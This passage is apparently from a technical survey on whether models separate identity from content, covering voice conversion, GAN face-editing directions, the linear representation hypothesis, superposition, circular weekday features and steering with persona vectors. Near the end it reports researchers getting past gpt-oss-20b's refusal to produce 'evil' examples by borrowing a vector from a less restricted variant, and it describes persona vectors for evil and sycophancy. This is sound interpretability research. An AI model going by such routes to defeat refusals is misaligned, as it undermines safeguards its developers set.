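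A rank of only 16 was enough to preserve the words, with fewer than 4% of characters wrong, but the voices were poor imitations. Imitation improved with rank up to about 200 and then got worse, probably because $C$ could then hold traces of the source speaker. Rank plays the same role here as code length does in AutoVC's bottleneck. At rank 100, on a different set of speakers, the EER was 35.2%, against 33.6% for an unrestricted map. Listeners rated similarity to the target at 64.2 out of 100 for the rank-100 map and 67.5 for the unrestricted one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

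### A speaker direction or a speaker map?

Kamper and colleagues conclude that sounds and speakers occupy distinct subspaces. Their results fit Tenenbaum and Freeman's bilinear model better than an additive code, the simplest version of that idea, since $CS_k$ multiplies shared content $C$ by a matrix $S_k$ for each speaker. If the code were additive, LinearVC could convert speaker A into speaker B just by adding the same vector to every frame. This translation changed the voice noticeably but imitated the target badly.

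The offset between speakers can still matter, because a rotation about the origin also moves a speaker's average. This is probably why allowing a translation as well as a rotation raised the EER only from 27.7% to 28.3%.

How can this be squared with the perpendicular speaker directions? Liu and colleagues' method averages a speaker's vectors over all sounds. The average keeps whatever the speaker adds to every sound, but can lose the ways in which the speaker changes one sound differently from another. Suppose the codes for two sounds are

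| Sound | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 1) | (4, −1) |
| Second | (−4, −1) | (−4, 1) |

The first coordinate identifies the sound, whoever is speaking. The second identifies the speaker only in combination with the first. Both speakers' averages are (0, 0), so averaging finds no speaker direction and translation has nothing to correct. Yet reversing the sign of the second coordinate converts the voice perfectly. Content has a direction here and identity doesn't. (Real networks clearly have an offset too, or subtracting averages would not have hidden the speaker so well.)

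If WavLM works partly like this, a single linear map should be able to extract the content for any speaker, including new ones. Two recent papers tried this. In *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026) fit one matrix $W$ and one offset $b$ so that $X_k W + b$ is as close as possible to $C$ for all the training speakers. They show that the error has three parts, so $W$ has to undo the average speaker matrix, filter out the directions in which speakers' matrices differ, and avoid amplifying noise. In the example above, reading off the first coordinate does all three. In their experiments, the shared map recovered $C$ more accurately than the pseudoinverse of the speaker's own matrix, which does not account for noise.

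They also prove that the estimated content space converges as the number of speakers grows, and two separate groups of speakers did give increasingly similar spaces. However, their bound on the distance to the true content space includes a noise term that doesn't shrink with more speakers. The true $C$ also has no fixed axes, for the same reason that the content vectors in Tenenbaum and Freeman's model have none.

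In *Universal Speech Content Factorization*, Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how much speaker information a shared map leaves in the content code. They measured how well frames of the same sound identified the speaker, so that differences in wording could not help. A higher equal error rate (EER) means that less speaker information remains. The EER was 21.77% for the original WavLM vectors and 36.40% for the content code, about halfway from there to the 50% expected by chance, so the code still contains a good deal of speaker information. Raising the rank from 75 to 1,024 changed the EER only to 35.33%, which indicates that most of the reduction in speaker information came from the choice of directions and little from the code's small size.

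### One map for all sounds?

LinearVC applies the same matrix to every sound. If changing the speaker affects vowels differently from hissing consonants, several matrices should work better than one. *SSL-GMMVC* (Tanabu, Nishijima and colleagues, 2026) sorts frames into overlapping clusters, fits a linear map and an offset to each cluster, and blends the results according to how likely a frame is to belong to each cluster. With one cluster, the method is equivalent to LinearVC with an offset.

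The gains were small and needed a lot of data. With 300 training sentences per speaker, the target-speaker EER was 25.73% for LinearVC, 26.37% for two clusters and 27.35% for four. With 100 sentences, four clusters did slightly worse than one map. Listeners' similarity ratings rose from 2.64 to 2.85 on a four-point scale with 300 sentences, but the margins of error overlapped.

With two clusters, the split largely followed the difference between resonant sounds, such as vowels and "m", and obstructed ones, such as "p" and "s". Different sounds may well call for slightly different maps, though one map accounts for most of the effect. The study covered only six speakers and at most four clusters, because more clusters made the estimates unstable, so it could have missed finer differences between sounds.

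Translation did even worse here than in Kamper and colleagues' tests, with an EER below 1%. A method that could shift and stretch each coordinate but not mix them reached 1.73% with one cluster and 4.22% with four. Letting the shift depend on the type of sound therefore helps, but much less than letting the coordinates mix.

Tanabu and colleagues also measured how far a conversion turns a frame's vector, and typically found 25° to 30°. (The vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) in the example are 28° apart.) The maps also shrank many directions, which they treat as part of the transformation between speakers, but regression on imperfectly paired frames tends to shrink its predictions anyway.

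### What the speaker matrices contain

Speaker *matrices* may vary along identifiable directions even if a speaker has no single direction among the speech vectors. In *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) flattened the matrices of 1,596 speakers into vectors and applied PCA. The direction of greatest variation was closely related to a speaker's average pitch and gender. In the content matrix, one column explained 72% of the variation in loudness, and another explained 37.5% of the variation in pitch.

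They then changed these values and listened to the result. Moving a speaker's matrix along its strongest direction shifted the average pitch from about 100 to 250 Hz, and large changes also altered the apparent gender of the voice. Adding a constant to the pitch column of the content matrix shifted the average pitch over a similar range, from 100 to 300 Hz, without altering the apparent gender.

Janse van Rensburg and colleagues suggest that the speaker matrix holds a person's average pitch and the content matrix holds how pitch rises and falls within a sentence. Their correlations fit this, but the second intervention complicates it. If a constant shift in the content matrix can change the average pitch, then that matrix can also hold average pitch, and could carry some of the source speaker's pitch into the converted speech.

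### Attribute directions in image generators

Image generators allow a similar test. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a generator turns a random vector into a picture and learns from a second network, which is trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generators below learned from face photographs with no labels for age, expression or anything else.

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) searched the random vectors used to generate faces for directions that control attributes such as smiling. They generated 500,000 faces, used a classifier to score each for an attribute, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They then trained a linear classifier on most of these faces' vectors to find a boundary between the two groups, and used the direction $n$ perpendicular to that boundary as the attribute's direction. To edit a face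 with vector $z$, they generated a new face from $z + \alpha n$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

For PGGAN, an older GAN, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of held-out clear cases and over 75% of the remaining faces. The edits also worked. For example, a direction learned only from faces turned left or right could turn a head smoothly. Large steps worked less well, and eventually the face no longer looked like the same person.

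Some edits changed more than one attribute. Making a face older also tended to make it male. Age, gender and glasses were correlated in the photographs used for training, and their directions in PGGAN had a similar pattern of correlations. Shen and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting from one direction its component along the other:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2.$$

If age is $n_1 = (1, 0)$ and gender is $n_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the corrected age direction is $(0.64, -0.48)$. Its dot product with $n_2$ is zero, so moving along it leaves the gender score unchanged, provided that score is linear. In the paper's examples, moving along the corrected direction made faces older with little change in gender.

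StyleGAN, a newer generator, transforms the random vector into a second code, $\mathcal W$, and draws the picture from that. The attribute directions in $\mathcal W$ were already almost perpendicular, so the correction had almost nothing to remove. Yet making a face older could still add glasses. Perpendicular directions give uncorrelated attributes when the codes form a round Gaussian cloud, but the codes in $\mathcal W$ don't. Another possible reason is that the attribute changes along a curve, which a linear classifier can only approximate.

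The edits also affected identity. Shen and colleagues used a recognition network to compare faces before and after each edit, on a scale where 0 means no change. In $\mathcal W$, adding a smile scored 0.21, changing gender 0.40 and turning the head 0.46. Turning the head shouldn't change identity, but recognition networks are sensitive to pose, as Deng and colleagues found with ArcFace, so some of the 0.46 may come from the measurement.

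### StyleSpace

The next version, StyleGAN2, has one more code between $\mathcal W$ and the picture. This code consists of a separate scale for each channel of each layer, much like the scales AdaIN computes in style transfer. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) calls the space of these 9,088 scales StyleSpace, or $\mathcal S$, and compares it with the two earlier codes on three measures. Disentanglement is high if each number in the code captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high if at most one number captures each attribute. Informativeness measures how accurately the code predicts the attributes.

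| Measure | Random vector ($\mathcal Z$) | $\mathcal W$ | $\mathcal S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Completeness | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Informativeness | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

These scores come from the clearest 2% of cases at each extreme of an attribute, so they may be lower for ordinary faces.

Changing a single channel often had a specific effect. Separate channels for the ear region controlled whether the ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. Wu and colleagues could usually find the channels for a chosen attribute from 10 to 30 example pictures, by looking for those whose average differed most consistently from normal.

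The generator computes $\mathcal S$ from $\mathcal W$ by linear maps plus constants, so $\mathcal S$ contains no information that $\mathcal W$ lacks. But its axes are more convenient, and its 9,088 scales allow combinations that the 512 numbers in $\mathcal W$ can't produce. Changing one scale alone will usually produce one of these combinations, which don't occur when the generator is used normally. The clean edits therefore show that the later layers can treat these features separately, but not necessarily that $\mathcal W$ keeps them separate.

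None of these directions changes identity as a face swap aims to, by replacing the person and keeping everything else. *FLUID* (2025) searches for a direction that does this in the innermost layer of a diffusion model, to disguise faces. It optimises the direction until the output looks like someone else, so success shows that such a change is possible but does not show that the model already had a direction for identity.

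### People as points in weight space

The original deepfake system stored each person in the weights of a decoder. Many users personalise image generators similarly, by training a diffusion model further on pictures of one person. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid and colleagues (2024) asked whether the resulting weights could serve as a code for identity.

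In the weights2weights space, each person is a point. To build the space, a small addition to the same diffusion model was trained for each of about 65,000 artificial people. Each addition has about 100,000 numbers, treated as one long vector, $\theta$. PCA reduced these vectors to 1,000 dimensions, and linear classifiers then found directions for attributes, as in InterFaceGAN. Moving a distance $\alpha$ along one of these directions, $n$, gives a new model, $\theta + \alpha n$, which draws the same person with, say, a beard in any picture. The directions correspond to traits that people share, much like the pitch direction among the speaker matrices.

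The edits preserved identity better than the alternatives. After an edit to narrow the eyes, a recognition network gave a similarity of 0.72 to the original person, compared with 0.52 when the change was made through the prompt. For gender edits, the figures were 0.45 and 0.39, so larger changes still lost much of the person's identity. The space also helped to capture a new person from a single photograph. Restricting the weights to it gave a similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.43 without the restriction and 0.69 for ordinary training on several pictures.

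Attribute directions became less similar to one another as Dravid and colleagues added more models, including pairs such as "male" and "beard". They say that a larger collection reduces spurious correlations. This can't fully explain the result for beards, because beards really are correlated with being male, and a larger sample won't remove that correlation. One possible reason is that two classifiers with similar labels fit much of the same noise when data are scarce, which makes their directions look more alike than they are.

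The linear structure may also depend on how the collection was made. Each added matrix is a product $BA$ of two smaller ones, and reversing the signs of both leaves the product unchanged. Two identical models could therefore be far apart in this space. Training every model from the same starting point would probably prevent this, but models from different sources might not show such a clear linear structure.

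Later systems still use directions, but in a different space. *Adapters as Data* (2026) builds on weights2weights by learning a further code for the added weights and making edits in that code. *HyperLoRA* (2025) divides the added weights into an identity part and a base part meant to absorb irrelevant features, so any separation between the two parts is partly due to the design.

*Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) edits the vectors that represent a person to the generator. One of its methods for finding an attribute's direction subtracts the average vector of faces without the attribute from the average of those with it, and another uses a linear classifier. Adding the direction for a beard or for rosy cheeks can give that attribute to different people. The method then rescales each person's vector to its original distance from the average face, so adding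 the same beard direction may move two people's vectors by different amounts and in different directions.

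## Whether language models store features as directions

Researchers who study language models often assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, which is that models normally store features of text, such as its language or tone, as directions in the space of their internal vectors. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector for each token, updates that vector layer by layer, and predicts the next token from the last layer's vector.

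The idea that models store features as directions is older than current language models. In 2013 researchers noticed that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman" in a space of word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one, so the success rate depends on the test. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the linear representation hypothesis for neural networks in general. By the survey's count, 447 new papers mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and many of them assumed it to justify a linear method.

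The strong form of the hypothesis is that *all* the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form is that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that other features are linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset for every claim.

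How accurately a linear probe reads a board position can depend on which feature it is trained to find. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but identified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move with 99% accuracy. Let $m = 1$ if the piece belongs to that player and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let $t = 1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The piece is black exactly when $mt = 1$. If the network stores $m$ and $t$ as two coordinates, a linear probe can read $m$, but no straight line separates the black cases, $(m, t) = (1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, from the white ones, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$.

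### Reading, changing and right angles

Even for one feature in one layer, the hypothesis can mean that a linear probe can read the feature, that adding a vector changes it in the output, or that independent features lie at right angles. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, the duplicated speaker coordinate described earlier was perfectly readable, but changing it did not change the voice. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish how a representation forms from whether the model uses it.

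Right angles are not necessary for the other two claims. Suppose a network stores features $a$ and $b$ as

$$a\,(1, 0) + b\,(1, 1) = (a + b,\; b).$$

The two directions are 45° apart, but a linear probe can still read both features exactly, because $b$ is the second number and $a$ is the first minus the second. Adding (1, 0) changes $a$ alone. The value of $b$ doesn't affect the reading of $a$ because the vector for reading $a$, (1, −1), is perpendicular to the vector for writing $b$, (1, 1).

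### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made these relations precise for the last step of a language model. There the model has a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far and a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word, and

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big).$$

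They define a concept as anything that can change in isolation, such as male to female. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language (English or French) are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because they can't vary independently.

A concept has a direction in their sense if the difference between the two word vectors points the same way for every pair of words that differ only in that concept, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". They prove that this direction then works as a linear probe on $\lambda$. Adding a second, related direction to $\lambda$ changes the concept without changing separable concepts.

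Training does not determine the angles between these directions. If we replace every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $(A^{-1})^\top\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, the probabilities stay the same but the angles can change. Tenenbaum and Freeman's bilinear model had the same ambiguity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) builds on this kind of ambiguity and concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same.

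Park and colleagues get around the ambiguity by choosing a measure of angle under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They call it a *causal inner product*. To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is no guide to its value on a separable one. With a further simplifying choice, this gives

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v,$$

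where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

Take a vocabulary of four words, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1), so by the ordinary measure they are 45° apart. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 8 \end{pmatrix},$$

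and the causal inner product of the two directions is $4 - 4 = 0$. The vector to add for gender is $\Sigma^{-1}(1, 0) = (4, -4)$. It raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. Adding the plain gender direction (1, 0) would raise both by 1, so the text would become more French as well as more female.

### How much the formal version explains

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair lined up with it better than random pairs did. It did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. With the prompt "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word, as predicted, and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

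Part of this success follows from the model's form. The log-odds between any two words are $\lambda \cdot (\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0))$, so a linear probe for that choice has to exist. The empirical finding is that many different word pairs share a direction.

I'd put much less weight on the right angles.

Most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but Lee and colleagues point out that multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ can make random vectors nearly perpendicular too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. The same criticism applies to a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the framework to over 900 concepts without natural opposites, such as being an animal. The pairs that are not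 perpendicular are more informative. In LLaMA-2, capitalisation overlapped with most of the language contrasts but not with French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals.

The theory also covers only the last layer, while most experiments find that probes and added vectors work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Another open problem is why models store some features as directions but not others. They cite a study of the models GPT-J and OLMo, in which a linear map could take a subject to its object for relations whose terms often appear together in the training text, such as country and capital. It could not do so for relations whose terms appear together less often, such as company and chief executive.

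### More features than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more features than that has to let some of them overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call *superposition*. They studied it in a tiny network that squeezes its input $x$ through a bottleneck and tries to rebuild it:

$$\hat x = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

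Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When few features are active at a time, the network can learn to store more features than the bottleneck has dimensions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that the directions form a regular polygon for some sizes.

With three features in two dimensions, the polygon is a triangle:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

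Any two of these vectors have a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and with $b = 0$ the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, and the ReLU turns them into ½, ½ and 0, so the output has the right features at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and the output is the same as when no feature is active.

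Overlap also means that editing one feature changes the readings of others. Suppose $v_1$ stands for an identity and $v_2$ for a piece of content that is currently active. Adding $v_1$ to change the identity lowers the content's reading from 1 to ½, and deleting everything along $v_1$ lowers it from 1 to ¾. Choosing a different inner product can't fix this, because none makes three vectors in a plane mutually perpendicular. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar counterexample in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* to argue for keeping linear directions but dropping the requirement that independent concepts be orthogonal.

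Large models have many more dimensions in which to store features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-2's vectors, typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so one active feature barely affects the measured value of another. A hundred active features with random directions would together shift that value by about 0.16, so superposition works only if most features are inactive most of the time. Features in superposition can still be read and changed approximately, but their directions can't all be at exact right angles to one another.

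### Days of the week in a circle

Features stored as overlapping directions still have one direction each. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of vectors. They sorted the dictionary for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters of similar entries and found clusters in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century lay in order around a circle.

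A two-dimensional pattern could be two separate one-dimensional features, like latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of the 1,000 on a score that combines both conditions.

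No single vector moves every day forward by one on such a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is a seventh of a turn further on, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that vector to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday, not Saturday. A rotation of about 51° moves every day forward by one, much as a quarter turn converted the voice in the rotational code.

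To see whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. On a similar task with months, Mistral solved 125 of 144 and Llama solved 143. GPT-2 solved 8 of the weekday problems, about as many as by guessing, even though it has the circle too. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the day to another position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did, so the plane of the circle is enough to represent the day.

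Lee and colleagues list other curved representations, including numbers on a spiral in models doing two-digit addition. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites recent work in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute the answer. It also cites work that traces such shapes to regularities in the training text.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

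Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Tuesday" moved the vector slightly towards Monday and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues retested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that time of day has its own direction, at 88° to the plane of the weekday circle. Clock times shifted the vector around the circle by at most 6.3°, about as far as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart.

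They then moved the vector halfway to the next day and measured the hour the model predicted in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving the vector the same distance along the time-of-day direction changed it by one to two hours.

When a prompt was evenly split between two days, the vector stayed close to one of them but moved 21% to 27% nearer the centre of the circle, so the gaps between days did not represent uncertainty either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. Their evidence covers only days of the week, which are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

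One result from Gupta and colleagues looks a lot like the additive code. In ordinary web text, vectors for the same weekday were widely scattered, typically by 0.65 times the circle's radius. When they swapped in the other six days after the same preceding words and subtracted the average of the seven vectors, the scatter fell to 0.23. So the preceding text mostly adds the same vector whatever the day is.

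### Subspaces in place of directions

Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in one sense, since each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The hypothesis remains useful in much the same way if linearity is understood in this sense. A linear classifier can still pick out any one day, because a straight line can cut off any corner of a heptagon, and a researcher can still replace the day by changing only two dimensions. But the usual strong form of the hypothesis, with one direction per feature, no longer holds, so we can't expect one added vector to produce the same change from every starting point. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suspects that this kind of mismatch between a single direction and a feature's representation makes some added vectors unreliable.

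The reply is also uninformative unless the subspace is low-dimensional, because any set of vectors lies in some linear subspace, even if it is the whole space. Showing separation also requires that other features mostly lie outside the subspace. The weekday plane does well on both counts, at least when the other feature is time of day. A harder case is a type of recurrent network that, according to Lee and colleagues, stores a token's position in concentric layers. If distance from the centre encodes position, then position and content can share the same directions, and no choice of subspaces will separate them.

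Some quantities seem to lie along a line. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to read dates from models' vectors. It found that years formed a more robust ordered axis than days or months, which depended more on the language and date format.

### Meaning and language

The way language models translate is their closest parallel to a face swapper's shared encoder. A text's language corresponds to identity, and its meaning to content. If "book" and "Buch" lead to the same internal code, the model can produce the word in any language from that code, just as a face swapper can draw either person from the same encoded expression.

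In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama 2 7B with *activation patching*, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. They used 200 pairs of prompts, and each prompt began with five worked examples. In one pair, the model had to translate "book" from German into Italian in the first run and "lemon" from French into Chinese in the second. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and checked which word the model produced.

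| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese (no effect) |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

So the output language reaches the last token before the concept does, and for a few layers one can change the language and keep the meaning. To change the meaning and keep the language, Dumas and colleagues copied the vectors of the word being translated, from a given layer onwards. When the copying started at layer 15 or earlier, the model produced the Chinese word for "book".

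These swaps work partly because language and meaning appear at different layers or tokens, so the swaps don't show that the two occupy different directions within one vector. The same results could also come from a model that stores "the German word for book" as a single code, without separating language from meaning, and has a separate mechanism for getting from German to Chinese.

Dumas and colleagues designed a third experiment to distinguish these possibilities. They averaged the vectors for the same concept over prompts in five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and inserted the average. If each language had its own unrelated code for "book", the average should not clearly represent "book". In the rotational code, for example, the average of the two speakers' "ah" lies exactly halfway between A's "ah" and A's "ee". Instead, the model produced the right Chinese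 word, with higher probability than before. Averaging over different example words within one language pair did not produce this gain, so the improvement seems to come from combining languages.

The model could also define the concept from an averaged vector about as well as from the word itself. The averaging result held in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya 23 8B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, though the stage with the old concept in the new language was less distinct in several of these models. Dumas and colleagues also mention a parallel study of factual questions in which language and content appeared in the opposite order, so the sequence depends on the task.

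This is good evidence for a shared code for meaning, at least for simple, picturable nouns, but weaker evidence that the code is independent of language. Averaging shrinks whatever differs between languages, and the rest of the model may not use what remains, just as a face decoder may not use a trace of the other person. The shared code could also lean towards English. Earlier work that Dumas and colleagues cite found that decoding the middle layers directly into words yields English words before words in the target language.

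In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the causal inner product to study the geometry of language directions. They used word translations to estimate a direction for each of the 28 possible pairs of four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Most pairs gave a consistent direction, though the signal was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular.

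We would expect this if each language had its own point and all the points were equally far apart, since the line between any two such points is perpendicular to the line between any other two. Some directions did not fit this pattern. The Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French text from Spanish text, and directions involving German overlapped with capitalisation, probably because German capitalises all nouns. Marinov and colleagues also report that the four languages of each family form the corners of a tetrahedron-like shape, but this adds little by itself because almost any four points do.

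Adding a language direction shifted the odds of individual words as expected, but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. The study covers only single-token words in languages that use the Latin alphabet. Words that are spelled the same in two languages, or that form part of other words, blur the directions further.

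## Steering vectors as a test of separation

Marinov and colleagues *steered* a model when they added a language direction to its vectors. A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, to strengthen or weaken some feature of the text. Steering is a stricter test than probing because it shows whether the rest of the model responds to the change. If a model fully separated character from content, a vector for one character trait would change that trait in every answer and change nothing else.

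### The same translation for every input

The usual recipe needs a set of texts $D^+$ that show the feature and a set $D^-$ that don't. The researcher runs both through the model, records the vector $h(x)$ at a chosen layer for each text, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

During generation, the researcher replaces each token's vector $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, and the later layers process the result as usual. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and a negative value weakens the feature.

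A swap is more flexible than a steering vector. Exchanging decoders can change each expression differently, and LinearVC's matrix can change each sound differently, but a steering vector shifts every input by the same distance in the same direction. That kind of uniform shift imitated voices badly. A steering vector also adds to whatever is already there instead of replacing it as a swap does, so a vector for flattery shifts a blunt answer and an already flattering one equally far.

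If the texts come in matched pairs, $v$ is the average of the differences within pairs. If the differences for two pairs are (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), which is 27° from each. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which is 72° from each. Adding $v$ gives the right mean in both cases, but each shifted text is 1 unit from its own target in the first case and 3 units away in the second.

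The subtraction also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets. If the rude answers are shorter than the polite ones, the vector for rudeness will partly be a vector for brevity.

### Persona vectors

In a language model, the closest things to identity and content are probably the character it plays and the substance of its answers. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, steering vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and a tendency to make things up. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. The model answers the same questions under two instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discard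 answers that fail either test, average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers for each instruction, and subtract the suppressed average from the trait average.

They applied an adapted version to OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Usable persona vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humour barely worked even at the end. Vectors from early copies also steered the finished chat model, yet the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, meaning they were more than 70° apart. Braun found something similar when comparing seven ways of prompting a model for training examples. The resulting vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that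 a vector is the model's own direction for the trait.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters by having three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 240 questions and five instructions for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and applied PCA to the averages. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. In ordinary chat, the directions of this persona space explained 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest concerns the content and syntax of the answers.

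This apparent separation between identity and content may be incomplete, because averaging over questions can hide how a role's effect varies between answers, just as averaging over sounds can hide how a speaker's effect varies between sounds. The persona directions could also carry content, as HuBERT's speaker subspace carried information about sounds.

The strongest direction ran from roles such as evaluator and consultant to ones such as bard and ghost. Lu and colleagues defined a similar direction, the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average role from the model's default character. Steering a model away from its default made it more likely to claim another identity. Qwen 3 32B tended to invent a human biography, while Gemma 2 27B tended to adopt nonhuman characters. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B shifted to mystical, theatrical prose. Stronger steering along a single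 axis can therefore change which kind of character a model adopts, as well as how strongly it adopts it.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested steering vectors for 53 traits. In Qwen3 8B, 28 traits were steerable, meaning that the model showed little of them by default but more when steered. Another 24 were already strong and rose little. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable and 29 were already strong. This second group includes all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. The small increases are partly a ceiling effect, because a trait had to score at least 70 out of 100 before steering to count as already strong. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test whether subtracting the vectors would weaken these traits.

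For one trait, evil, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to make a vector. Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a less restricted version of the model and added it to the original. The original's average score for evil then reached 62 at the best layer, so a failed extraction doesn't show that a model lacks a usable direction.

### What else changes

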